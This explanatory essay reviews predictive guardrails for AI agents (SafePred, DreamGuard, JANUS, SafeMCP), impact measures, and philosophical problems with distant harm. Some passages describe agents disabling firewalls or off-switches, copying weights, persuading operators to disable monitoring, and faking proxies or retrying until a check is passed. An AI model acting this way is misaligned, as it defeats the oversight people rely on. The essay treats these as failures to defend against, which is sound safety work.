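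Chen and colleagues give two reasons to distrust long simulations. Developers usually train world models to predict the next state, and when such a model builds each prediction on its previous one, the predicted states drift away from the real ones. An attacker or a change in the environment can also introduce a new danger at any step, and a simulation of limited length may end before that step. The first reason is sound, but the second applies equally to a summary, because a summary written before an attack can't include it either. A summary can still describe a general danger, such as the loss of a record, without specifying the sequence of events that makes it matter.

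The model then uses both predictions to list the policies that the action would violate, and a fixed rule turns the list into a risk score. If the score is no higher than a threshold, the action runs. Otherwise the model outputs an explanation of which policy the action would violate and what would happen, along with a safer approach. The agent adds this output to its prompt, revises its plan and proposes another action, up to a maximum number of attempts. In one run, SafePred predicted that the agent would enter the placeholder "password" at an administrator prompt, which could have left a credential in logs or scripts. After the warning, the agent stopped and waited for the user to type the real password.

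This design could easily miss the deletion of the access logs. The prompt covers long-term effects on the agent's own task, and if that task is to free up disk space, deleting forty gigabytes advances it considerably. The language model may well predict the audit, but the guardrail blocks the deletion only if the loss of records violates one of its listed policies.

Chen and colleagues tested SafePred with a GPT-4o agent on the desktop tasks in OS-Harm and on WASP, in which web pages contain planted instructions. They compared it with HarmonyGuard, which judges actions against the same kind of policies but makes no forecast.

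| Guardrail | OS-Harm: followed policies | OS-Harm: completed task | WASP: followed policies | WASP: completed task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 22% | 54.8% | 63.1% |
| HarmonyGuard | 93% | 24% | 92.9% | 76.2% |
| SafePred | 99% | 35% | 97.6% | 97.6% |

These scores are weak evidence of how well guardrails predict delayed harm. Chen and colleagues class every WASP attack as a short-term risk, along with 56 of the 100 OS-Harm tasks. The other 44 carry long-term risks, such as leaving insecure code in a program. The agent followed the policies in 41 of those 44 tasks without any guardrail and in all 44 with SafePred, so the evidence that SafePred prevents long-term harm is a difference of three tasks. A general safety prompt also scored 44 out of 44, but the agent completed only one of the tasks with that prompt. The paper reports a completion rate of 35 per cent for SafePred on the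 long-term tasks, but its other figures imply about 25 per cent, compared with 23 per cent for the unguarded agent.

When Chen and colleagues removed the long-term prediction, policy compliance on these tasks fell back to 93 per cent, the same as with no guardrail. This is consistent with the prediction having caused the improvement. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that existing tests contain few delayed or cumulative harms. SafePred nearly doubled the tokens used per task and roughly tripled the time.

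### Training a score for approaching hazard

Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026) found in *DreamGuard* that SafePred takes 7 to 19 seconds per call, depending on the test. Their own guardrail takes 25 milliseconds on average, because it writes no text and never rereads the whole record.

DreamGuard summarises the run so far in a running state, a fixed-length list of numbers that a small neural network updates after every step. A separate language model, which Lin and colleagues leave unchanged, converts the task, the latest observation and the proposed action into numbers. The network uses these to predict the running state after the action, then calculates two scores from that prediction. The hazard score estimates whether the action would itself cause harm. The approach score, which the paper calls prefix risk, estimates whether the run is heading towards a harmful action.

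Training starts with ordinary prediction: the network learns to forecast, in numerical form, what the agent will observe next. Lin and colleagues then train the two scores on runs in which they have marked the first hazardous action. For the hazard score, the label is 1 at a hazardous action and 0 elsewhere. For the approach score, the label also covers the steps leading up to the hazard:

label = 1 if the action is itself hazardous

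label = exp(−(d − 1)/ρ) if the first hazard is d steps away and d is between 1 and K

label = 0 otherwise

With K set to 3 and ρ set to 1.5, an action one step before the hazard gets a label of 1, an action two steps before gets 0.51, and an action three steps before gets 0.26. Earlier actions get 0.

Because the label fades with distance from the harm, the score, like a discounted one, combines how likely harm is with how soon it would come. A score of 0.26 could mean that harm is certain in three steps, or that there is about a one in four chance of it at the next step. The fading is partly deliberate, since early signs of danger are usually weak and a guard trained to treat them all as certain harm would raise many false alarms. But the score is not a probability of harm, so nobody can compare it with an acceptable level of risk, such as 1 per cent.

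While the agent runs, DreamGuard smooths the approach score in two ways. One average covers the whole run and gives more weight to recent steps, and the other covers only the last few steps. It then combines both averages with the hazard score:

combined score = 1 − (1 − w₁ × hazard score) × (1 − w₂ × running average) × (1 − w₃ × recent average)

The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ come from tuning. With all of them set to 1, a hazard score of 0.1 and averages of 0.4 and 0.5 give a combined score of 0.73, so several moderate signals can add up to a strong one. The verdict follows from two thresholds:

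- Block if the hazard score reaches the block threshold.
- Otherwise, hold if the combined score reaches the hold threshold.
- Otherwise, pass.

A block and a hold both stop the action before it runs. A hold means the evidence is weaker or has built up over several steps, and it calls for a cautious response such as a review.

Lin and colleagues calibrate the thresholds on runs known to be safe. They record each run's highest score at any step and set the threshold so that only a chosen share of the runs would cross it. This limits false alarms per run instead of per step, so a long harmless run doesn't get thousands of separate chances to set off the alarm. The limit holds only if later runs resemble the calibration runs.

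On held-out runs from *SafetyDrift*, DreamGuard intervened before the first hazard in 96.3 per cent of unsafe runs, on average 3.63 steps early, and raised false alarms on 3.7 per cent of safe ones. These percentages match 26 of 27 unsafe runs and 1 of 27 safe ones, so the test was probably very small. The false-alarm rate is lower than the 12 per cent a rule based only on task type would produce, which suggests that the guard learned something about individual runs. But the average lead of 3.63 steps is longer than the three steps the labels cover, so at least some alarms must have come at steps where the training label was zero. The guard could have raised those alarms by recognising a risky type of task.

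The guard warned early less often on other tests, where Lin and colleagues used it without retraining. On ASSE-Security, which covers threats such as data leaks and prompt injection, it intervened before the first hazard in 34.8 per cent of unsafe runs. Most hazards in that test are immediate, so they give fewer signs in advance. The approach score still helped, since without it early interventions fell to 25.8 per cent and false alarms rose from 9.8 to 24.9 per cent.

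The last test put several guards in front of a live GPT-5.1 agent for 100 cases of up to six steps each.

| Guard | Safety rate (48 unsafe cases) | Utility rate (52 harmless cases) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.75% | 94.23% |
| SafePred | 41.67% | 67.31% |
| TS-Guard | 66.67% | 90.38% |
| DreamGuard | 72.92% | 90.38% |

TS-Guard, the step-level guard that Mou and colleagues built, judges the current call without forecasting later ones. DreamGuard handled only three more of the 48 unsafe cases than TS-Guard did, and the two scored the same on harmless cases. Over six steps, a forecast seems to add little to a good judgement of the current call. The thresholds were also loose, since Lin and colleagues list a permitted false-alarm level of 0.6 for this test. By their definition, that would let up to 60 per cent of safe calibration runs trigger a hold.

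### Rewarding a forecast for its effect on the verdict

A forecast can be accurate but useless to a guardrail. For example, it might correctly predict that an agent will rename two columns in a spreadsheet but omit that a client can see the file. *JANUS* (Xiong, Hao and colleagues, 2026) therefore rewards forecasts for both their accuracy and the quality of the verdicts they lead to. In its main example, an agent has set up graphics software on a shared machine and later plans to install a newer driver for another job. The new driver would break the earlier setup, so the guardrail has to connect the proposed update with the agent's work on a previous task.

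Their training data comes from simulated runs in which language models play the agent and its tools. GPT-5.5 picked out decision points in each run, labelled everything before each point as safe, unsafe or potentially unsafe, and summarised what came after. This produced 75,180 examples. The guard model learns to write its own summary of the future from the first part of the run, and then to give a verdict based on both. The reward for a summary is:

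reward = (1 − λ) × similarity to the true summary + λ × average score of the verdicts based on it

Similarity depends on whether each summary supports the other, and a verdict scores well if it matches the label and has the right format. With λ = 0.5, a summary with a similarity of 0.6 and an average verdict score of 0.8 gets a score of 0.7.

Xiong and colleagues tried several values of λ on three tests. The table shows the average rate of successful attacks and other unsafe outcomes, and the share of harmless tasks the agent completed on AgentDojo.

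| λ | Unsafe outcomes | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (similarity only) | 14.5% | 35.1% |
| 0.25 | 7.8% | 56.7% |
| 0.5 | 7.2% | 68.0% |
| 0.75 | 3.4% | 46.4% |
| 1 (verdict only) | 12.9% | 39.2% |

With λ = 0.5, the agent completed as many harmless tasks as it did with no guard. If only the verdict is rewarded, a false warning that happens to produce the right verdict earns the full reward. Even at 0.5, half the reward doesn't depend on whether the forecast is true. The verdict score comes from labelled recordings, so it doesn't reward the guard for effects after deployment, a kind of reward that Bengio and colleagues want to rule out. But the guard is no longer trained only to predict accurately.

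Forecasting clearly reduced unsafe outcomes. When Xiong and colleagues removed the written summary of the forecast at run time, unsafe outcomes rose from 7.2 to 12.3 per cent, and when they also removed forecasting from the training, the rate reached 14.9 per cent. Giving the guard a summary of what really happened next lowered the rate only from 7.2 to 5.2 per cent. Perfect foresight would therefore have removed about two more percentage points on these tests, and the remaining failures had other causes.

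Another experiment limited how much of the run the guard could read. The average rate of unsafe outcomes was 28.0 per cent with the first quarter of the run, 17.5 per cent with half, 12.1 per cent with three quarters and 7.2 per cent with all of it. The effect was largest on LPS-Bench, which tests long plans for computer-using agents, where the rate fell from 49.8 to 7.5 per cent. With only the first quarter of those runs, a version of Qwen3Guard that makes no forecast did better than the forecasting guard, at 33.2 per cent. Most of the forecasting guard's advantage on long plans came from evidence that appeared later in the run.

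### Whether forecasts make agents safer

Overall safety scores can't show whether accurate forecasts are the reason a guardrail works. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examined each step between forecast and outcome separately. The simulated tasks came from HarnessAudit, which covers office work with rules about tools and information, and IS-Bench, which covers household chores. Four language models acted as agents, and in the main comparison each also served as its own predictor, using SafePred's method of direct prediction.

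Each agent worked under three conditions. In the first, it received no forecasts. In the second, it could consult the predictor but was free to ignore the forecasts. In the third, a gate blocked proposed actions with a high predicted risk and prompted the agent to try again. The table compares the first and third conditions. Office scores run from 0 to 100, and the last column gives the share of household tasks that the agent completed with confirmed safety.

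| Agent | Office safety | Office task completion | Safe household success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 → 85.1 | 83.6 → 82.4 | 23.0% → 22.4% |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 → 72.2 | 88.1 → 88.2 | 20.4% → 33.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 → 74.5 | 85.7 → 77.3 | 28.3% → 21.2% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 → 78.3 | 89.8 → 85.2 | 27.5% → 26.0% |

The gate made all four agents safer at office work, though two of them completed noticeably fewer tasks. In the household tasks, it helped only Gemini. It used 6.31 times as many tokens as the unguarded agent in the office tasks and 3.15 times as many in the household tasks, because every proposal needed a forecast and every block led to another proposal.

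Optional advice had much less effect. Office safety fell by 3.4 points for Qwen and 1.9 for GLM, and rose by 0.6 for Gemini and 2.6 for GPT-5.6-Terra. The agents consulted the predictor in 25 to 47 per cent of office runs. They changed their next action after about nine in ten consultations, but the recorded rate at which an unsafe action became a safe one was 0 to 20 per cent. In some runs the agent treated a forecast of zero risk as confirmation of what it had already prepared. One agent submitted a compliance report on that basis, and the evaluator then recorded an access violation.

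### Recall beyond the next action

To test the forecasts on their own, Zhao and colleagues gave seven models the first part of a recorded run and a proposed action, and asked whether the proposed action or a specific later one would be risky. Horizon 1 is the proposed action, horizon 2 is the next one, and so on, up to 6 in the office tasks and 3 in the household tasks. Each forecast covers a single action, so a forecast at horizon 4 doesn't cover the three before it.

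The most relevant measure is recall, the share of truly risky actions that the predictor flags. When most actions are safe, accuracy can be high even if recall is poor. If 10 actions in 100 are risky and a predictor flags only 2 of them, with no false alarms, its accuracy is 92 per cent and its recall is 20 per cent. Zhao and colleagues found that several models kept fairly high accuracy at longer horizons while their recall dropped sharply after horizon 1.

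Recall did not decline steadily or in every case. In the office tasks, Qwen3.5-27B had lower recall at every later horizon than at horizon 1, whichever policies and prediction method it used, but its recall sometimes rose from one horizon to the next. Qwen-AgentWorld, a model trained to predict how agents' surroundings change, had comparatively stable recall when it judged the later action directly. In the household tasks, some models' recall rose again at horizon 3. Giving the predictor the full safety rules for the task could improve recall, so it missed some risks because it lacked the rules.

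The same experiment bears on SafePred's decision to avoid long simulations. Zhao and colleagues compared direct prediction with a method that imagines each intermediate step. For Qwen3.5-27B with the full rules, step-by-step simulation was more accurate at horizon 6, but it had lower recall and was worse at naming the rule the agent would break. Those weaknesses favour direct prediction for a guardrail. However, the ranking changed with the model, the measure and the horizon, so the result is weak evidence for preferring either method in general.

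It is hard to tell how much of the drop in recall comes from failing to understand harm. The correct answer at horizon 6 is the label of the action that the agent took five steps later in the recording, so the predictor has to guess what the agent will do and then judge whether that is risky. Suppose an agent drafts a report containing customers' names. A predictor may understand that publishing the names would be harmful but expect the agent to remove them first. If the recorded agent published them anyway, the test counts a missed risk, although the predictor was wrong about the agent's behaviour, not about the harm. If the predictor expects publication one step too early, the test counts a false alarm at one horizon and a miss at the next.

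A guardrail must predict both the agent's later actions and their consequences if its forecast assumes that the agent carries on as usual. It has far less need to predict the actions if the system fixes the continuation, for example by requiring a safe fallback. One way to test the two abilities separately would be to give the predictor the later actions and have it predict only their consequences. Xiong and colleagues' test with the true future comes close, but their summaries also describe how the risk unfolds, which reveals part of the answer.

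### When the forecast is deliberately wrong

Zhao and colleagues also altered the gate's forecasts to test whether the agents depended on the forecasts' content. The figures below are for Qwen3.5-27B on the office tasks.

| Forecast given to the guardrail | Safety | Task completion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8 | 83.6 |
| Normal | 85.1 | 82.4 |
| Explanation replaced by unrelated text | 88.6 | 71.9 |
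| Inverted | 90.1 | 13.7 |
| Result of trying the action in a sandbox | 84.7 | 78.3 |

Inverted forecasts, which label safe actions risky and risky ones safe, produced the highest safety score in the table. This is probably because most proposed actions are safe, so an inverted gate blocks most of them, and an agent that does almost nothing breaks few rules. With Gemini, the inverted gate reached a perfect safety score of 100 but a completion score of only 4.7. Because any guardrail can reach high safety by blocking nearly everything, a safety score means little without a completion score.

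Zhao and colleagues replaced the explanation with unrelated text and removed the suggested alternatives, but kept the judgement of whether the action was risky. The gate could therefore still block the right actions. The agent lost the information it needed to find a safer way to do the task, which fits the drop of about ten points in completion. The result shows that Qwen didn't need a relevant explanation to stay safe, but not that the forecast behind the gate was unnecessary.

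In the sandbox condition, the system ran each proposed action in a separate copy of the environment and gave the gate the observed result instead of a forecast. For Qwen and GLM, this was about as safe as using an ordinary forecast, and for Gemini it raised the score from 72.2 to 82.4. All three models still committed violations. Knowing exactly what an action does next is evidently not enough to prevent violations, either because later actions cause them or because the sandbox's safety checks don't cover every rule.

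One household run shows how a correct forecast can fail to prevent harm. The agent proposed pouring water into a mug beside a live power strip. The gate blocked this and returned advice to switch off the strip first, but the simulator didn't allow that. When the agent proposed pouring again, the predictor's output included the same hazard but described it as manageable with careful pouring, and gave a risk of 0.45. This was below the threshold of 0.7, so the action went ahead and failed the safety check.

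### Forecasts of real events

All of these tests measure the horizon in steps of a simulated task, and none of them runs for days. Prediction markets provide some evidence about longer periods, because they list questions about real events and record when each answer becomes known. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) compares language models' forecasts with market prices at different times before the answer is known. It measures error with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). Lower scores are better. For example, a forecast of 80 per cent for an event that happens scores 0.04.

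Both the models and the markets generally became more accurate as the outcome got closer. Some models beat the market early on, but the market was the most accurate shortly before the end because it adjusted rapidly to news. Long forecasts are therefore harder for any forecaster, partly because much of the relevant information isn't yet available. By the last three hours, much of it has arrived.

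Results on market questions probably also overstate how well a forecaster would do as a guardrail. Market questions are about whether something will happen, while a guardrail has to estimate how much one action would change the chance of it happening. The harms that matter most for a guardrail are also rare. If a type of action causes harm once in a thousand times, a predictor that always answers zero never blocks anything, yet it gets a nearly perfect Brier score of 0.001.

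## Harm that comes too late or too thinly spread to forecast

Two kinds of harm can get past a guardrail even if its forecasts are accurate. Delayed harm comes from a single action whose large effect falls after the forecast's horizon. For example, a forecast that runs from Monday to Friday leaves out an audit the following week. Diffuse harm may fall well within the horizon, but it comes from many actions that each add too little to notice. A longer horizon can bring delayed harm into the forecast, but it doesn't make each contribution to a diffuse harm any larger.

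### A million small pushes

Suppose an agent posts misleading comments before a referendum in which the harmful result has a 50 per cent chance. One comment raises that chance by one in a million, to 50.0001 per cent. This adds about 0.000004 to the log-odds, because near 50 per cent the log-odds change by about four times as much as the probability. With α = 1, the rule that Bengio and colleagues proposed in 2026 blocks only actions that add at least 250,000 times as much.

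If a million comments each add the same 0.000004 to the log-odds, the guardrail allows every one, even though together they raise the log-odds by 4 and the chance of the harmful result from 50 to about 98 per cent.

Lowering the threshold would be impractical. To catch one comment, α would have to be below 0.000004, and nobody could check whether the predictor's estimates were that accurate. Detecting a difference of one in a million by experiment would take about four trillion cases with the comment and another four trillion without it. Ordinary estimation errors would be far larger than the threshold, so the guardrail would block harmless actions more or less at random. Only a limit that covers many actions together, such as one for the whole deployment, would take the total harm into account.

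### Why an unlimited horizon is no cure

Removing the time limit on harm prediction would cover delayed harm, but over unlimited time almost every action helps to cause some harm. *The Paralysis Argument* (MacAskill and Mogensen, 2019) uses this fact against moral views on which doing harm is worse than allowing it. The same reasoning applies to a guardrail that strictly bans causing harm.

Their example is a drive to the supermarket to buy milk. The car slightly delays other drivers, some of whom will conceive a child that day. A difference of a few milliseconds can change which sperm fertilises the egg, and so which person is born. The drive then helps cause everything that person does, including their effects on later births. The average American motorist has three or four accidents in a lifetime, and about three accidents in a thousand are fatal. The drive will eventually lead to deaths.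 It will probably prevent about as many, but nobody can predict who will live or die.

On the views in question, the lives saved don't make up for the deaths. MacAskill and Mogensen illustrate this with a pair of enchanted dice that pay a dollar to anyone who rolls them. A result below the average saves a life, and any other result kills someone. People who hold these views would refuse to roll, and MacAskill and Mogensen argue that driving to the supermarket is much the same gamble.

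In an invented example, a death that someone causes counts as −2, a death they merely allow counts as −1, and a life saved counts as +1 whether they cause or allow the rescue. If the drive eventually causes one death and saves one life, it scores −1. Staying at home, which merely allows one death and one rescue, scores 0. By the same calculation, doing nothing scores better than almost any other action. MacAskill and Mogensen consider this conclusion absurd and take it as a reason to reject the moral views that lead to it.

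### Replies to the argument

The philosopher James Lenman holds that effects nobody could foresee should not normally count in judging an action. MacAskill and Mogensen reply that there is no sensible place to draw the line. If people could ignore any outcome below a fixed probability, they would be allowed to press a button whose chance of killing a million people was just under it, so the cut-off has to depend on how bad the outcome would be. A guardrail that rounds small probabilities down to zero also needs a cut-off that depends on the severity of the harm.

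Another objection is that causing harm through such a long, tangled chain may not count as doing harm. MacAskill and Mogensen reply with the example of a magician's box full of unknown machinery. Someone who presses its button, knowing that this will kill a person in the front row, has plainly done harm, however many mechanisms lie in between. They also reject the objections that other people in the chain act voluntarily, that each affected person is as likely to gain as to lose, and that many of those affected would otherwise never have existed.

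Their own solution is to accept a demanding duty to improve the long-term future, which gives people strong reasons to act. This doesn't help a guardrail, because a veto can only stop actions.

*Deontology, the paralysis argument and altruistic longtermism*, an online forum discussion, offers a more useful reply. It proposes a narrower definition of causing, in which an act causes an outcome by making it more likely than the alternatives would. By this definition, a schoolteacher did not cause the birth of a former pupil's child, even though the child would not exist if the teacher had kept the pupil late one day.

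### How far comparing with abstention helps

The 2026 rule uses much the same narrow idea, because it compares the chance of H if the system acts with the chance if it abstains. As far as anyone can tell, a given person is no more likely to die in a crash decades from now if the drive takes place than if it doesn't. The rise in log-odds is zero, so the rule allows the drive. The rule gives the same result whether the driver would be doing harm or allowing it.

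The comparison works only if H describes an outcome without mentioning who caused it. Suppose the designers define H as "something the agent did leads to a death". Abstaining makes H impossible, while acting makes it almost certain over unlimited time, so the guardrail blocks everything. Dalrymple's 2024 example of a safety specification comes close to this, because it limits the harm the AI causes without setting an end date. If harm includes deaths at the end of long, accidental chains of events, hardly any action could satisfy the specification.

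An outcome with no end date causes the opposite problem. Sooner or later, someone will almost certainly need a record that the server no longer has, whether or not the agent deletes the logs on Monday. If the probabilities with and without the deletion are both above the guardrail's cap, the guardrail clips them to the same value, calculates a rise of zero, and allows the deletion.

### When distant effects cancel

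In the supermarket example, the unforeseeable deaths and rescues cancel because we have no reason to expect driving to cause more of either than staying at home. In *Cluelessness*, Greaves (2016) calls this a simple case and defends treating the two possibilities as equally likely. In a complex case, there are reasons to expect distant effects in both directions, but no clear way to weigh them.

Deleting old access logs could be a complex case. The logs may contain personal data that an intruder could steal, so deleting them protects people. But the company may need them to trace an intruder, so deleting them could let an attack continue longer. Both effects come from losing the logs, not from the timing of the deletion, and there is no reason to assume they are equally large.

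*The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that the distinction fails and that cluelessness is a bigger problem than Greaves believes. A designer doesn't need a sharp boundary if they check how much the verdict depends on the weights given to the competing theories. Suppose that deleting the logs raises the chance of serious harm from 10 to 30 per cent on one theory and lowers it from 30 to 10 per cent on another. With equal weights, the average is 20 per cent whether or not the agent deletes the logs. If the first theory has 90 per cent of the weight, deletion raises the log-odds by just over 1 and a guardrail with α = 1 blocks it, though the reliability of that verdict depends on the evidence for the weights.

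If a guardrail relies on the most alarming plausible theory, opposing theories no longer cancel out, even in simple cases. It would use only the first theory, on which the log-odds rise by about 1.35, and block the deletion even if the theories had equal weights. Theories on which an action prevents harm would never count in the action's favour. This restores the imbalance between harms and benefits that led to paralysis.

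### Forecasting a nearer sign

Instead of the distant harm itself, a guardrail can forecast something that happens sooner and usually comes before it. Four signs are especially useful:

- Irreversibility, as when an agent erases the only copy of the logs.
- Lost options, as when it spends the money set aside for repairs.
- New power or resources, as when it obtains an administrator's password.
- Weaker oversight, as when it switches off an alarm.

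Bengio and colleagues give examples of the last kind. A system could reduce people's ability to inspect, retrain or shut it down by copying its weights to an external server, setting up lasting communication channels outside the audited systems, or persuading operators to disable monitoring. A predictor can forecast whether a command will copy the weights far more easily than it can forecast what the copy might do in five years.

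Economists face a similar problem when they want to know the effect of a training scheme on earnings ten years later. Susan Athey and colleagues developed the surrogate index, which combines several early measurements, such as employment in the first year, into a prediction of the later outcome. It relies on the early measurements capturing everything about the scheme that affects the later outcome. For a guardrail, the condition is:

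P(H | signs, action) = P(H | signs)

Once the signs are known, knowing which action produced them must not change the forecast. The link between the signs and the harm must also be the same in the new setting as in the records used to estimate it.

Suppose the sign is "a copy of the logs exists". If the agent encrypts the copy and loses the key, the sign is present but the auditor can't read the logs. The condition fails because the way the agent made the copy affects the risk. "Someone has restored the logs from the copy" is a better sign, though it takes longer to check.

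A delay also gives other people time to act. Bugni, Canay and McBride (2023), in *Decomposition and Interpretation of Treatment Effects in Settings with Delayed Outcomes*, point out that the first action may influence these later actions, which may in turn affect the outcome. The deleted logs might still be recoverable from the disk on Monday evening, but they are lost if an administrator notices the free space on Tuesday and fills it with a new database. A sign measured on Monday would miss this loss, even though the deletion prompted the administrator to use the space.

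### Measuring lost options

Researchers in reinforcement learning have tried to measure lost options. An impact measure compares the world after an agent's action with a baseline, and the agent loses reward in proportion to the difference. A guardrail could set a limit on that difference for each action.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, measure how many situations the agent can no longer bring about:

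penalty = average over all states s of max(R(baseline, s) − R(current, s), 0)

R(x, s) is 1 if the agent can certainly get from state x to state s and 0 if it can't get there at all. In the discounted version, R is also lower when getting there takes longer. If there are twenty states and the agent could reach all of them from the baseline but only fifteen after its action, the penalty is 0.25. Making new states reachable does not reduce the penalty.

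A simpler measure checks only whether the agent can return to the baseline. It gives the same maximum penalty for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred. In one test, an agent had to push a box out of its way and could not exactly undo either available push. The simpler measure penalized both pushes equally, although one trapped the box in a corner and the other left it where the agent could still move it. The agent took the shorter route and trapped the box. With relative reachability, it took the longer route.

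### What doing nothing leaves out

The baseline matters as much as the measure. Krakovna and colleagues compared three, each with a different fault.

| Baseline | What the present state is compared with | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The world when the agent began | The agent prevents changes that have nothing to do with it, such as a diner eating sushi from a conveyor belt |
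| Inaction | The world if the agent had never acted | The agent saves a vase from falling off a belt, collects the reward, then puts it back to break |
| Stepwise inaction | The world if the agent had skipped its latest action | The penalty misses effects that take time |

The stepwise baseline is the closest to the 2026 guardrail, which also compares one action with abstaining from it. Suppose an agent puts a vase on the belt. One step later the vase is still intact, so the penalty is small. By the time the vase breaks, it would have broken even if the agent had skipped its latest action, so the agent gets no penalty for the break.

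The remedy is to simulate two futures, one from the state after the action and one from the state without it, assuming that the agent does nothing more in either. The vase breaks only in the future with the action, so the breakage counts against that action. On the server, this method would catch an agent that shortened how long logs are kept, because the clean-up script deletes the older logs only in the future with that change.

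Krakovna and colleagues compare the future after an action with a simulated future in which the agent does nothing. They average the difference over all later steps, discounting more distant steps more heavily. The comparison therefore catches harm that comes soon after the action but gives very little weight to harm that comes much later.

Doing nothing can also be a poor baseline. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a car on a winding road, where doing nothing leads to a crash, so spilling coffee in the car adds no penalty by comparison. The baseline can also miss a failure to clean up. Suppose a guardrail lets an agent open a port in the company's firewall to download an update because the agent plans to close the port afterwards. If the agent stops before closing it, the stepwise comparison adds no penalty, because leaving the port open is the same as doing nothing.

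### Preserving the ability to pursue other goals

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, measure options by how well the agent could pursue other goals. They call the method attainable utility preservation. The designers choose a set of auxiliary goals, which may be random, and calculate:

penalty = sum over auxiliary goals i of |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, nothing)|

Q_i(s, a) is the total discounted reward the agent could earn for goal i if it took action a in state s and then pursued that goal as well as possible. An action that breaks expensive machinery lowers Q for every goal that needs it. Turner and colleagues found that as few as five random goals, none of which had to describe what the designers wanted, were enough to prevent side effects in one of their small grid worlds.

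The penalty counts gains as well as losses, so it also measures new power. A penalty for losses alone would not discourage an agent from disabling its off-switch, because an agent that can keep running becomes better able to pursue almost any goal.

The off-switch also shows why a one-step comparison can fail. Suppose the only auxiliary goal is to stay switched on, worth 1 point per step, with a discount factor of 0.996. If the agent disables the switch now, it can earn 1/(1 − 0.996), or 250 points. If it does nothing now, it will shut down unless it disables the switch at the next step. Q assumes the best later actions for the auxiliary goal, which include disabling the switch, so the value of doing nothing now is 249 points. The penalty for disabling the switch now is therefore only 1 point. If the comparison instead simulates continued inaction, the agent shuts down in one future and keeps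 running in the other, and the penalty rises to roughly 250 points.

Turner and colleagues changed one part of the method at a time and tested the agent in grid worlds that lasted at most 20 steps.

| Version | Left the off-switch alone | Left the rescued vase safe | Let a pallet pass undisturbed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| No simulated inaction | No | Yes | Yes |
| Losses only | No | Yes | Yes |
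| Baseline: agent never acted | Yes | No | Yes |
| Baseline: starting state | No | Yes | No |

Only the full method passed every test, but it simulated just nine steps ahead, so it would miss any harm that took longer to appear. It also measures the agent's own options, so an agent that never needs the access logs loses nothing by deleting them, unless one of its auxiliary goals involves reading them.

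The designers must also decide how much weight to give the penalty. In some of the tests, a weight above 1 stopped the agent from ever finishing its task. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) adjusts the weight while the system runs and guarantees a limit on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes. It also allows any kind of score in place of the Q-values, which makes the method easier to apply outside grid worlds. When harm is delayed, though, the outcomes needed to adjust the weight could arrive long after the agent has gone on to other actions.

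### Limiting power through tools

A language-model agent's power depends largely on its tools. Many agents get theirs through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting to outside software. *SafeMCP* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) defines power as the set of tools available in the current state and limits that set before the agent chooses its next call.

In the SafeMCP example, an agent logs in as an administrator to complete a task, which gives it access to a tool that disables the firewall. Without a limit, the agent disables the firewall to keep its access, which exposes the system to a data breach. If SafeMCP removes that tool from the list, the agent opens only the ports it needs.

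For each proposed call, SafeMCP predicts the resulting state and labels it safe, critical or unsafe. In a critical state, no harm has happened yet but a further call could cause it. If the predicted state is unsafe, SafeMCP blocks the call. Otherwise the call runs, and SafeMCP removes the tools it predicts would be dangerous in the new state. The forecast therefore covers the proposed call and the one after it, so it can miss harm that takes three more harmless-looking calls to occur.

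Wang and colleagues tested SafeMCP on 112 prompts that tempt an agent to seek power. With GPT-4o-mini as the agent, the safety rate rose from 37 to 92 per cent and the share of expected work completed rose from 17 to 35 per cent. On AgentHarm, with GPT-4o, the score on harmful requests fell from 0.51 to 0.17, while the score on harmless ones fell only from 0.79 to 0.76. SafeMCP's training used simulated tools from AgentHarm but nothing from Agent-SafetyBench, so Agent-SafetyBench is a better test of how well it generalises. Average safety on that benchmark rose from 31.2 to 77.6 per cent.

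Training to predict the environment contributed to these results. When Wang and colleagues left out that stage, GPT-4o-mini's score on AgentHarm's harmful requests rose from 0.19 to 0.26. None of the tests tracks the consequences of new power after a run ends, so they don't show how well limiting tools prevents distant harm.

Under SafeMCP's theory, an agent may have no permitted tool when every tool carries some risk. The theory permits a tool only if the probability of reaching an unsafe state is exactly zero, and it counts a state as unsafe only if failure has already happened or every available action is certain to lead to it. If every tool carries a 1 per cent risk, the current state is not unsafe, yet no tool is permitted. This contradicts the paper's claim that every state not already unsafe has at least one permitted tool. A strict ban on risk would paralyse the agent here too. The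 trained model avoids this in practice because it outputs labels instead of checking for a probability of zero.

### How an agent can defeat a proxy

A sign that predicts harm well in past records can stop working once an agent has a reason to avoid showing it. If a guardrail allows any deletion as long as a backup file exists, an agent under pressure to free up space may learn to create an empty file with the right name. The agent doesn't have to intend to deceive, because training that rewards finished tasks will favour whatever gets past the check.

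Repeated attempts have a similar effect even without training. Suppose a sign misses 1 per cent of harmful plans, and the agent keeps proposing different versions of one of them. If the misses are independent, the chance that at least one of 300 versions gets through is about 95 per cent. So the error rate on ordinary plans is a poor guide to the rate on plans that an agent has selected for passing.

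Impact measures also have loopholes. *Dynamic inconsistency of the inaction and initial state baseline* describes how an agent may accept a small loss to restrict its own later abilities. If completing the task would make it better at an auxiliary goal, it can limit itself elsewhere to cancel out the gain and reduce its penalty. *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures* discusses whether an agent could escape the penalty by creating a second agent to act for it. It could not if the baseline assumes the original agent never acted, because whatever the second agent does still counts as a change. The stepwise baseline is weaker because, once the second agent exists, its actions continue even if the first does nothing.

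Designers can strengthen a proxy by choosing signs that are hard to fake. For example, restoring the logs from the backup is a better test than looking for a backup file. Designers can also keep checking whether actions that pass still lead to as little harm as before, though they have to wait longer for the results when harm is delayed.

### Gradual harm from a chatbot

Harm can be both delayed and thinly spread. Bengio and colleagues describe a mental-health chatbot whose replies pass through a guardrail. The harm, H, is severe mental-health harm to a number of users who were healthy at the start. Over a long period, many replies each make a user slightly more vulnerable, and this happens in many separate conversations, so no single reply causes H.

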